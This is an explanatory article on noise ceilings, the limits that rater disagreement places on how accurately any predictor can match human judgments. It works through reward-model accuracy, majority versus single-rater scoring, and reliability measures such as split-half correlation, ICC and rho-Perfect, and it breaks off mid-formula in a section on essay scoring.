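# Noise ceilings: the best accuracy attainable when predicting human judgments

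## What a noise ceiling is

A noise ceiling is the best expected score that any predictor could reach against a given kind of human label. The limit exists because people who judge the same thing often disagree, and a predictor that gives one answer cannot match them all. Noise ceilings matter wherever success is measured against human judgment, as in grading essays, rating recorded speech, comparing images, or training chatbots to give answers that people prefer.

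Take two chatbot responses to the same question, A and B, and suppose that 70% of all the people who might judge them would choose A. One of these people, picked at random, makes a choice. A predictor that has seen only the two responses tries to guess it. If the predictor always answers A, it is right 70% of the time, and answering B now and then does not help. A predictor that answers A with probability s is right with probability

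0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s,

which rises with s and peaks at 0.7 when s is 1. More training data or a larger model would not change this, because the two responses contain no information about which person will turn up to judge them. A predictor that knew something about the person might do better, but that is a different task with a different ceiling.

The thing being judged, here the pair of responses, is the item, and a person who judges items is a rater. The vote share is the fraction of the whole rater population that would give a certain answer on an item, so the vote share for A is 70%. Nobody observes a vote share directly, and a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of it.

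### Reward models

Developers train reward models on pairs of this kind. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use one. They first train a language model on example answers that people wrote. They then ask raters to compare pairs of the model's responses, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they fit a reward model to the raters' choices and adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

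The usual way of fitting a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The scores of a well-fitted reward model can be used to estimate the vote share. Equal scores give an estimate of 50%, and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70% for the higher-scoring response. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap. It is the fraction of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring response.

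Human choices are the standard because there is no better one. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code, but general conversation has "no such oracle" (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models*). Accuracy against human choices is hard to interpret on its own. *DualEval* (2026), a work on evaluating language models, reports that a proprietary reward model was 87.5% accurate on 120 mathematics pairs and 74.2% accurate on 376 general ones, excluding ties. The reward model may be better at mathematics, or raters may agree more about mathematics, which would raise the ceiling there. The two accuracies are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

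### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An invented dataset makes the arithmetic concrete. It has 1,000 response pairs. The rater population splits 95:5 on 400 of them, 75:25 on another 300, and 50:50 on the last 300. Each pair carries the choice of one rater drawn at random. The best predictor gives the popular answer on every pair, and on the evenly split pairs either answer is as good as the other. Its expected accuracy is

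0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.755.

The noise ceiling against one random rater is 75.5%. The other 24.5% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the general formula for two-way choices. The Bayes error is the average, over all items, of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is one option's vote share. Here the smaller shares are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5, and their weighted average is 0.245.

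The ceiling is an expected accuracy, so an observed score can exceed it by chance. Even a perfect predictor's score depends on which raters are drawn and has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points on 1,000 labels. An observed accuracy of 77% would therefore not contradict a ceiling of 75.5%.

Rater-rater agreement is a different quantity: how often two raters drawn at random give the same answer on the same item. They agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Over the whole dataset that comes to

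0.4 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6995,

or 70.0%.

| Vote share | Pairs | Best predictor matches one random rater | Two random raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 400 | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| 75:25 | 300 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 50:50 | 300 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 75.5% | 70.0% |

The numbers differ because the best predictor always gives the popular answer, while a second rater sometimes does not. On a 75:25 pair, the second rater gives the unpopular answer a quarter of the time. Each time, the chance of matching the first rater drops from 75% to 25%, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 points. On a 95:5 pair, the drop is 90 points but happens only 5% of the time, so the average loss is 4.5 points. On an evenly split pair, either answer matches the first rater half the time, so there is no loss.

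Rater-rater agreement determines a range for the ceiling, but not its exact value. For each pair, let d be the share of raters who chose the more popular answer minus the share who chose the other, which is 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in the example. The ceiling is then (1 + the mean of d)/2, and agreement is (1 + the mean of d²)/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the mean of d² and at most the square root of the mean of d². If agreement is a, the ceiling for a two-way choice is therefore between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

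Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between raters on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human choices between chatbot responses. If the raters judged independently, the ceiling for predicting one rater's choices is anywhere from 63% to 75.5% (the match with the invented dataset's ceiling is a coincidence). The low end applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the high end applies if every pair has the same vote share. We can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether a reward model that scores 70% on such data is several points below the ceiling or has beaten it by luck.

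### Graded ratings

Many human judgments are numbers on a scale. An item's true score is the average rating it would get from the whole rater population, and the basic model of a graded rating is

rating = true score + error.

If an essay has a true score of 6.2 and a rater gives it a 7, the error is +0.8. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states the usual assumptions that errors average zero and are independent. The zero average follows from the definition of the true score, provided that the raters are a fair sample of the population. Independence means that knowing one rater's error on an item doesn't help predict another's. It fails if raters see each other's scores or if they all come from one group whose taste differs from everyone else's. Many standard formulas also assume that raters disagree equally on every item. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin,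 2026) drops that assumption because, in datasets of rated speech and films, raters disagree far more on some items than on others.

"True" has a narrow meaning here, so an essay can have a high true score despite a factual mistake that most raters overlook. "Error" has a broad meaning, and Cumlin counts different readings of the scale, personal taste and the time of day among its sources. The model treats a careful rater's minority opinion as noise, just as it does a careless rating.

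Reliability is the share of the variance in observed ratings that comes from true scores. If the ratings of a set of essays have a variance of 4, and differences in true score account for 3 of it, reliability is 0.75. The best predictor returns the true score of each item, but its correlation with the ratings is below 1 because the ratings contain error. The highest correlation a predictor can reach is the square root of reliability, about 0.87 here.

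### Where the idea came from

The idea dates back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for unreliable measurement. Random errors in two measures pull the correlation between them toward zero, but if we know how reliable each measure is, we can calculate what the correlation would have been without the errors. Applied in reverse, the same reasoning gives the highest correlation possible with ratings that contain random errors.

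For choices between categories, the Bayes error, a concept from pattern recognition, sets the limit. Ushio and colleagues credit its formula to a 1968 paper by Cover and list attempts to estimate it going back to 1975. They say an estimate is useful because further work on a model already close to the limit wastes money and energy, and because a score above the limit may be a sign that the model was trained on the test questions.

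The name "noise ceiling" comes from neuroscience, where researchers test computational models by predicting measured brain activity. Measurements differ when the same person sees the same picture twice, so even a correct model falls short of a perfect score. Nili and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, define the noise ceiling as the score that the unknown true model is expected to reach, given the noise in the data. They recommend looking for a better model if the best one is below the ceiling. If the best model has reached a low ceiling, they recommend improving the experiment, because the data are too noisy to reveal any remaining flaws in the model. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, keep this definition but also count differences between people as noise.

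Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) caution in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* that this ceiling is one of many possible bounds. It accounts only for noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. A real model, such as a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons, learns from a limited sample, so it can fall short of the ceiling even when its design is right.

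### Three numbers called a ceiling

Work on language models has since used "noise ceiling" for three quantities: the score of the best possible predictor, the score of one typical rater, and the agreement between two raters. Only the first is an upper limit on prediction accuracy.

The typical rater's score came to be used as a ceiling when the idea was borrowed from neuroscience. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compares language models with human judges on 20 tasks, cites the toolbox of Nili and colleagues for its "upper bound", the average agreement between a single rater's answers and the pooled answers of all raters. It adds that models may exceed this bound because it is an estimate. More simply, a good model might exceed it because a single rater has quirks that pooling removes and that the model need not share. In the invented dataset, 700 pairs have a popular answer.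 A typical rater gives that answer on 86.4% of them, and the best predictor gives it on all of them. The score of one typical rater against the others is better described as a human-level benchmark. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* reports both quantities and distinguishes them, although it calls both ceilings.

Rater-rater agreement is lower still when individual raters are noisy, and it misleads most when the model is scored against a different target. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four raters labelled 168 images, and pairs of them gave the same label 57.6% of the time. The paper treats this as a human ceiling, yet its automatic judge matched the majority label of the four on 67.9% of the images. The gap is wider in *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models rate scientific figures. Two raters are within one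 point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the model is within one point of the mean rating 93.4% of the time. A mean varies less than a single rating, so it is easier to predict, and the paper warns that the two percentages measure different things.

Under strong assumptions, one can calculate a ceiling from the rate at which raters agree. *TripScore* (2025), on judging travel plans, assumes that each rater gives the correct answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the two remaining answers at random. Observed agreement of 71.7% then implies an r of about 83.9%, since 0.839² + 0.161²/2 ≈ 0.717. If this assumption holds, a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match a random rater 83.9% of the time, twelve points above the agreement rate. However, the calculation also assumes that every item is equally hard, which is seldom true of real items.

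Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, give two ceilings for the same data. Panels of five professional designers compared computer-generated graphics, and a predictor had to match each panel's majority label. The average designer agreed with that majority 74.1% of the time, which Zhu and colleagues call the single-rater ceiling. They also calculate a cap of 76.7% for a hypothetical predictor that is always right when the panel splits 5–0 or 4–1 and no better than chance when it splits 3–2. Their trained model reached 61.1%.

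The cap of 76.7% is also a convention, and the true limit could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a predictor can beat chance on some 3–2 splits. If 70% of designers would choose the same option in a pair, that option wins 70% of 3–2 splits, so a predictor that knows the popular answer is right on 70% of them. The limit could be lower because a panel of five will sometimes vote 4–1 against the answer that most designers would give, and the best predictor is wrong on those pairs.

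## Choosing what the predictor is scored against

A dataset's ceiling depends on the kind of label the predictor has to match. The invented dataset's ceiling of 75.5% is for predicting one random rater's vote. Many evaluations instead use the majority label of a panel, as Zhu and colleagues did with their five designers. Majority labels are easier to predict than single votes, so their ceilings are higher.

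Suppose that three raters judge each pair and the answer with more votes becomes the label. If p is the vote share of the popular answer, all three raters choose it with probability p³. Exactly two choose it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the dissenter. The majority label is therefore the popular answer with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

This comes to 0.993 on a 95:5 pair, 0.844 on a 75:25 pair and 0.5 on an evenly split pair. The best predictor still gives the popular answer every time, so its expected accuracy is

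0.4 × 0.993 + 0.3 × 0.844 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.800.

For a panel of five, the same reasoning gives p³(10 − 15p + 6p²) and a ceiling of 81.8%.

| Target | 95:5 pairs | 75:25 pairs | 50:50 pairs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 95.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.5% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 84.4% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 89.6% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Panel without limit | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 85.0% |

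A reward model that scores 78% against majorities of three is two points below its ceiling. Comparing that score with 75.5% would wrongly suggest that the model had exceeded the ceiling.

The 85% figure depends on the last 300 pairs being split exactly evenly. If they were split 51:49, a large enough panel would always find the popular answer, and the ceiling would rise to 100%. However, finding that answer 98% of the time would take about 10,000 raters per pair.

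### Scoring against one rater at a time

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend that, in most cases, a classifier be scored against each rater's labels separately and the scores then averaged. The usual argument for scoring against majority labels instead is that pooling votes removes the quirks of individual raters.

Their advice depends on whether each item has an objectively correct answer and whether all mistakes are equally bad. A tumour is either present or absent, but no fact settles whether a joke is funny. A missed tumour does the patient the same harm however many radiologists would have caught it, but the hospital may face a greater legal risk if 90% would have caught it than if only 60% would have.

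When there is no objective answer, Resnick and colleagues define a classifier's usefulness as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater. They recommend the same measure, as a practical choice, when a correct answer exists but mistakes on obvious items are worse than other mistakes. When a correct answer exists and all mistakes are equally bad, they recommend scoring against the correct answers, such as biopsy results. If those answers are unavailable, they find no theoretical justification for any particular size of rater panel.

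Scoring a predictor against one random rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of its usefulness, defined as its average score over all the raters who might judge each item. The score against one random rater is a random draw from those scores, and the expected value of a random draw is the average. Averaging over more raters makes the estimate steadier but doesn't change its expected value. In the invented dataset, the best predictor's score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points with one vote per pair. Averaging its scores against five votes per pair reduces this to 0.5 points, and the ceiling stays at 75.5%. Scoring against the majority of the same five votes would raise the ceiling to 81.8%.

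Scoring against majority labels can overstate how often a classifier agrees with individual people. Suppose that raters split 60:40 on every item and a classifier always gives the more popular answer. It agrees with 60% of people, but its expected score is 64.8% against a majority of three and 68.3% against a majority of five. The score approaches 100% as the panel grows, because the 40% who disagree rarely decide the label in a large panel.

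Majority labels can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose that model X gives the unpopular answer on 100 of the 75:25 pairs in the invented dataset, and model Y gives it on 60 of the 95:5 pairs. Both give the popular answer on all the other pairs that have one. Against one random rater, X scores 70.5% and Y scores 70.1%. Against a majority of three, X scores 73.1% and Y scores 74.1%. The ranking changes because single-rater scoring penalises a mistake on a 95:5 pair almost twice as heavily as one on a 75:25 pair, while scoring against the majority of a very large panel penalises them equally.

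The proof follows almost directly from the definition of usefulness, so the case for single-rater scoring depends on whether that definition suits the task. It suits a chatbot that gives the same answer to everyone, because the score is then the share of users who would have preferred the answer they got. It is less suitable if raters often click the wrong button, because Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that single-rater scores are then biased estimates of agreement with people's real judgments.

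The choice of target can matter a great deal. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied a well-known dataset of online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. Models reportedly reached a ROC AUC of 0.95 when scored against pooled labels. (ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.) Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority answer, and it reached only 0.73 against each rater's settled opinion. A rater's settled opinion is the answer they would give most often if asked repeatedly.

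A classifier that only answers yes or no can reach an ROC AUC of at most 0.73, which Gordon and colleagues treat as the limit for any classifier. A predictor that ranked comments by their vote share could score higher, so the ceiling depends on the metric as well as the label.

### When there is a fact behind the votes

Majority labels work well when nearly everyone agrees. Gordon and colleagues give the example of asking whether an image contains a cat, and found that their correction made little difference on such tasks.

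Majority labels also help when a question has a correct answer but raters sometimes get it wrong. Resnick and colleagues consider a classifier that is right on 99% of items, scored against raters who err on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The classifier agrees with one rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. The five-rater score is closer to the classifier's true accuracy but still 11 points too low.

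Even here, a larger panel can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Resnick and colleagues give another example, in which the classifiers' true accuracies are 74% and 64%. The better one scores higher against a single rater (61.52% to 61.44%) but lower against the majority of three raters (63.14% to 63.31%). They concede that such reversals involve small differences. Detecting a lead of 0.08 points would take hundreds of thousands of items, so single-rater scoring would be of little practical help in this case either.

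When a question has a factually correct answer, a model can be right more often than the ceiling on agreement with raters. Suppose the popular answer is wrong on 60 of the 75:25 pairs in the invented dataset. A model that was right on every pair would score 72.5% against one random rater, three points below the ceiling, while a model that shared the majority's mistakes could reach it.

A classifier's score against imperfect labels does not reveal its true accuracy. Resnick and colleagues describe labels that are right on 90 of 100 items. A perfect classifier matches those 90 labels and scores 90%. A second classifier that matches all ten wrong labels and gets ten of the other items wrong also scores 90%, but it is right on only 80 items. To tell the two apart, one needs to know how often each classifier's mistakes coincide with the raters' mistakes.

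Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, make assumptions about those mistakes and derive two bounds on accuracy against an unseen truth. The bound on raters starts from how often they agree. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right when another rater is right as in general. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and so

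average accuracy of raters ≤ √(average agreement between raters).

Raters in the invented dataset agree 70.0% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer, the average rater could therefore be right on at most 83.6% of pairs. With few raters, the exact bound is looser because its calculation also includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves.

The model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority label, provided that when the majority label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. Resnick and colleagues' 80% classifier fails this condition because it repeats every mistake in the labels. A reward model trained on human choices might fail it too, since it can learn any mistake that raters regularly share.

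Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten raters named the most common colour in 100 images of coloured shapes, and raters named the most common shape in another 100 images. Both assumptions held, but the models in these tests were object detectors trained on computer-generated images, so they had not learned from the raters' answers.

Xu and colleagues then analyzed SNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They calculated that the average rater could be at most 90.4% accurate. The best model they considered matched the pooled human label 91.9% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the average rater if the assumptions hold. The assumptions are less certain to hold here because the model had learned from human labels. Neither bound limits how accurate a model can be. Xu and colleagues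 recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions.

### Who the raters are and what the predictor knows

Choosing a target includes choosing the raters, because vote shares differ between groups. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sen and others in which algorithms that did well against labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, sometimes did worse against labels from other groups. Doctors might split 95:5 between two medical answers, while patients split 55:45. If only doctors rate the pair, the ceiling is 95%, but that doesn't show how well a model could predict patients' choices.

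Now suppose that the population is half doctors and half patients, and that the predictor is given each rater's group. This doesn't help on this pair, because both groups lean towards the same answer. The best guess is the same for everyone and is right 75% of the time. Group information helps when the groups lean in opposite directions. If one group prefers A by 90:10 and the other prefers B by 90:10, the pair as a whole is evenly split, and knowing each rater's group can raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. If all 300 evenly split pairs in the invented dataset were like this, the ceiling would rise from 75.5% to 87.5%.

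Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the general result. Let z be the probability that a particular rater chooses A, and let E denote the average over raters. The ceiling on a pair is

max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

if the predictor must answer before it knows who is rating, and

E[max(z, 1 − z)]

if it knows the rater. Knowing the rater never lowers the ceiling, and it raises the ceiling whenever some raters lean towards A and others towards B.

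To test this idea, they created artificial raters who each like or dislike 13 features of a response, such as its length. These raters are fully consistent, so a predictor given their likes and dislikes could be right every time. But if raters are as likely to like each feature as to dislike it, the population splits evenly on every pair of responses, and a predictor that gives the same answer for everyone is right only half the time. In one comparison, their adaptive reward model was given ten choices by each new rater and then correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

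*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its results show how far apart the scores of better- and worse-informed predictors can be. A language model that received each user's criteria chose the right response 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the subject, while the best reward model reached 75.9%. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes the gap to reward models failing to infer what users want, rather than to noise in the labels. The language model's high scores show that the criteria almost completely determine the labels, but not that anyone could infer the criteria from the information available to the reward models. The ceiling for those models might therefore be well below 98%.

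### Noise or legitimate difference

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic text, summarises the main arguments. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in an item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people's disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings are collected. Perspectivist researchers want to preserve different opinions instead of reducing them to a single label.

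The limit on a single answer's accuracy is the same whether the raters in the minority are careless or have different tastes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) accepts that disagreement is informative and still calculates how far it limits accuracy. Predicting the full range of opinion does not remove the limit on decisions because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, a platform must eventually either remove a comment or leave it up.

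The objection does affect which target to choose and which differences a predictor should try to learn. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error in labels: difficult items, stable tendencies of individual raters, and momentary slips. If there is one shared truth, a rater's stable tendency to differ from it is an error, but if each rater has their own valid answer, a personalised predictor should learn part of that tendency. Slips are noise in both cases. *NUTMEG* (2025), a statistical model, applies a similar distinction to groups. It estimates a separate correct label for each group of raters and gives less weight to careless raters.

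Removing slips creates yet another target with its own ceiling. If raters accidentally give the opposite of their real opinion with probability f, an observed vote share of p corresponds to a share of real opinions of

(p − f) / (1 − 2f).

If f is 5%, the 95:5 pairs in the invented dataset become unanimous, the 75:25 pairs become about 78:22, and the evenly split pairs stay the same. The ceiling for predicting one rater's real opinion is then 78.3%, compared with 75.5% for predicting the vote. To estimate f directly, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions again.

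Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest that how to treat disagreement should depend on the task. When raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement almost certainly means that someone has made a mistake, but when they identify sexist language, much of it reflects their experiences and beliefs. Tasks such as classifying images fall between these extremes, because guidelines help but some images are ambiguous.

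Overly strict guidelines can raise agreement by changing what raters are asked to judge. Kraus and Kroll describe a project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Its detailed rules produced high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A high ceiling on those labels would be of little use to anyone studying what viewers consider violent.

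### What to write down before computing a ceiling

Five choices define the target: the rater population, the label, the metric, the treatment of ties, and the information the predictor receives. It is best to record them before computing any scores, because changing them later can make a model look better or worse even when its predictions stay the same.

The metric determines what counts as a good prediction. In the invented dataset, one predictor forecasts the exact vote share on every pair, and another always forecasts the popular answer with complete certainty, picking either answer on evenly split pairs. Both have an expected accuracy of 75.5%, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the vote (1 for A, 0 for B), so lower is better. The first predictor's expected score is 0.150, the best possible against single votes, and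 the second's is 0.245. A perfect forecast would have an error of zero if it were scored against the vote shares instead.

Researchers also measure calibration, meaning whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. When raters disagree, researchers must decide what counts as right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures calibration against the label of a randomly drawn rater and also reports the Brier score.

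Researchers must also choose how to average. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes between averaging over raters and averaging over individual labels. A person who supplied half the labels accounts for half of an average over labels, but has no more influence than anyone else on an average over raters.

The way an analyst handles ties can change the ceiling more than the number of raters does. Suppose two raters judge each pair in the invented dataset. If a coin toss decides the label whenever they disagree, the ceiling is 75.5%, the same as for one rater. If the analyst discards those pairs instead, about 700 remain, and their ceiling is 86.5%. The ceiling rises because discarding ties removes more of the contested pairs than of the clear ones. Kraus and Kroll describe other ways to settle disagreements, such as discussion among the raters or a decision by an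 additional rater. Each produces a different kind of label, so the ceiling may differ too.

For the invented dataset, a complete record of the target might specify that raters are drawn with equal probability from the adult users of one chatbot, that the predictor is scored against one vote per pair, and that it sees only the prompt and the two responses. It might also specify that the score is accuracy, with all pairs counting equally, and that there are no ties because raters had to choose. The ceiling for that target is 75.5%.

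## Graded ratings: split-half reliability and the ceiling on correlation

The ceiling of the invented dataset follows from its vote shares, but nobody knows the true scores of real essays or images, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the disagreement among raters. With graded ratings, they usually measure a model's accuracy as the correlation between its predictions and the items' mean ratings. The split-half method estimates the highest correlation any predictor could reach.

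### The split-half method

Suppose that eight raters each grade the same set of essays. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the raters at random into two groups of four, and calculate each essay's mean rating within each group.
2. Correlate the two sets of means across the essays.
3. Repeat with new random divisions and average the correlations. Call the average r.
4. Calculate 2r/(1 + r), which is known as the Spearman–Brown correction. The result is the reliability of the eight-rater mean.
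5. Take the square root of the reliability. This is the ceiling.

If r is 0.60, the reliability is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and the ceiling is √0.75, or about 0.87. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.70 with the eight-rater means reaches 81% of the ceiling.

Eight raters can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Averaging over many splits keeps the result from depending on any one of them, but it still depends on which raters and essays were chosen. *A new type of pictorial database*, which presents ratings of two-colour silhouettes, used 1,000 random splits of its American raters. The reliability of their arousal ratings (how stirred up an image makes people feel) stayed between 0.920 and 0.929. The range is narrow, so 1,000 splits were plenty, but a new group of raters could still give a reliability outside it.

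When ratings are almost pure noise, the two halves can correlate negatively, and the formula no longer gives a meaningful ceiling. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero in that case, which in effect assumes that no model could beat chance.

### Why the ceiling is the square root of reliability

Let T be an item's true score, e the average error of its raters, and Y = T + e its mean rating. Errors are unrelated to true scores, so the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T. A predictor that returned every true score exactly would therefore have a correlation with the ratings of

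Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)),

and Var(T)/Var(Y) is the reliability.

No other predictor can do better. Nothing about an item reveals its raters' errors, so a model's predictions M can match the ratings only by matching the true scores:

correlation of M with Y = (correlation of M with T) × √reliability.

The correlation of M with T is at most 1, which gives the ceiling. The same equation shows that the 81%, which is 0.70 divided by the ceiling, estimates the correlation between the model's predictions and the true scores. This is Spearman's 1904 correction, applied only to the human ratings.

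The correlation between two halves is lower than the ceiling because both halves contain errors. In the essay example, suppose that true scores have a variance of 3 and one rater's errors have a variance of 8. Averaging four raters cuts the error variance to 2, so the halves correlate at 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60. Averaging all eight cuts it to 1, so the reliability of the full mean is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. With the Spearman–Brown correction, we can get from 0.60 to 0.75 without knowing the variances. If the true scores have variance Var(T) and each half has error variance v, the halves correlate at r = Var(T)/(Var(T) + v). The full mean has error variance v/2, so its reliability is Var(T)/(Var(T) + v/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r).

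The method also works on votes if we count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, so that a pair's true score is its vote share for A. Suppose each pair in the invented dataset has eight votes and A is the popular answer as often as B. The half-means would correlate at about 0.73, which gives a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. The ceiling on correlation with single votes would be 0.63, and a predictor has to return the vote shares to reach it. One that only names the popular answer reaches the accuracy ceiling of 75.5%, but its correlation with single votes is 0.51.

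### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, gives the same reliability without dividing the raters. It compares how much ratings vary within an item with how much the item means vary. If every item has k ratings, let W be the average variance of the ratings within an item, and let B be k times the variance of the item means. The reliability of the mean of k ratings is then

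ICC(1,k) = (B − W) / B.

In the essay example, W is 8 and the eight-rater means have a variance of 4, so B is 32 and ICC(1,8) is 24/32 = 0.75. The reliability of a single rating is

ICC(1,1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W),

which comes to 24/88, or 0.27. The square root of that, 0.52, is the ceiling for predicting one rater's grades, so an analyst has to use the version that matches the target.

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, obtained almost the same numbers from real ratings. They asked 921 people and four language models how strongly properties such as pleasantness applied to a word. People rated 323 word-property combinations, once with the word alone and once in each of two sentences. Each combination received 8 to 20 ratings in each setting, so Kolling and colleagues repeatedly drew eight at random to give every item the same number of ratings.

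In sentences meant to weaken the link between word and property, a single rating had a reliability of 0.27 and the mean of eight had a reliability of 0.74, so the ceiling was 0.86. The models' average score correlated at 0.69 with the human means, which is 81% of the ceiling (95% confidence interval 74% to 86%). For words without a sentence, the correlation and the ceiling were both higher, at 0.73 and 0.92, and the models reached 80% of the ceiling. Judged by raw correlation, the models look worse on words in these sentences, but the difference disappears once we allow for the noisier human ratings.

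The forms of the ICC differ in how they treat strict and lenient raters. If the same raters judge every item, a strict rater lowers every item's mean by the same amount, which does not affect a correlation. ICC(1,k) still counts that strictness as noise, as does ICC(2,k), a common form that measures absolute agreement, so both can make the ceiling look too low. ICC(3,k) ignores constant differences between raters, which makes it the better match for a correlation when every rater judges every item.

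This may be why, in *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, the reliability of the pictures' arousal ratings was 0.77 by ICC(2,k) but 0.84 by split halves. The two methods gave nearly identical reliabilities for valence (how pleasant a picture is) and for relevance.

### Uneven numbers of ratings

Many datasets have far more ratings for some items than for others. Suppose that half the essays have 4 ratings and half have 16, with the same variances as before. The error variance of the mean is 2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, or 1.25 on average, so the ceiling is √(3/4.25) = 0.84. Using the average of 10 ratings for every essay would give √(3/3.8) = 0.89. This is too high because having 4 ratings instead of 10 raises the error variance more than having 16 instead of 10 lowers it.

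Cumlin avoids this problem by estimating the noise separately for each item. The formula for the ceiling, which Cumlin calls ρ-Perfect, is

ρ-Perfect = √(1 − N/V).

V is the variance of the item means, and N estimates how much of V is noise. For an item with n ratings, the noise estimate is the variance of those ratings (calculated with n − 1 in the denominator) divided by n. N is the average of these estimates over all items. When every item has the same number of ratings, the result is practically the same as the square root of ICC(1,k).

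The formula still assumes that raters' errors on any one item are uncorrelated. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items because the result is a limit on a correlation, and at least three ratings per item because the formula requires a variance for each item.

If the formula is right, the square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset with two such rounds, so he divided the raters of four datasets at random, calculated ρ-Perfect from one half, and compared its square with the correlation between the halves. BVCC has 4,974 speech clips with eight ratings each, and SOMOS has 20,100 speech clips with about 18 each. MERP has 60 songs rated for emotional intensity, and MovieLens has 1,349 films with 5 to 583 ratings each.

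| Dataset | Correlation between halves | ρ-Perfect squared | ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 |
| MovieLens | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 |
| SOMOS | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 |
| MERP | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 |

ρ-Perfect came closer than ICC(2,k) on all four datasets, although only slightly on SOMOS. On MovieLens, ICC(2,k) was badly wrong. It implied a ceiling of 0.95 for half the ratings, while the correlation between the halves implied 0.85. It also made MovieLens look more reliable than BVCC, even though its halves agreed less. Cumlin's likely explanation is the uneven number of ratings per film, since ICC(2,k) assumes equal numbers.

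### Three reference values for essay scoring

Researchers usually evaluate automated essay graders with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). To calculate it, take the average squared difference between two sets of scores, divide it by the average that random pairing would produce, and subtract the result from one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses the approximation

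QWK ≈ r × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

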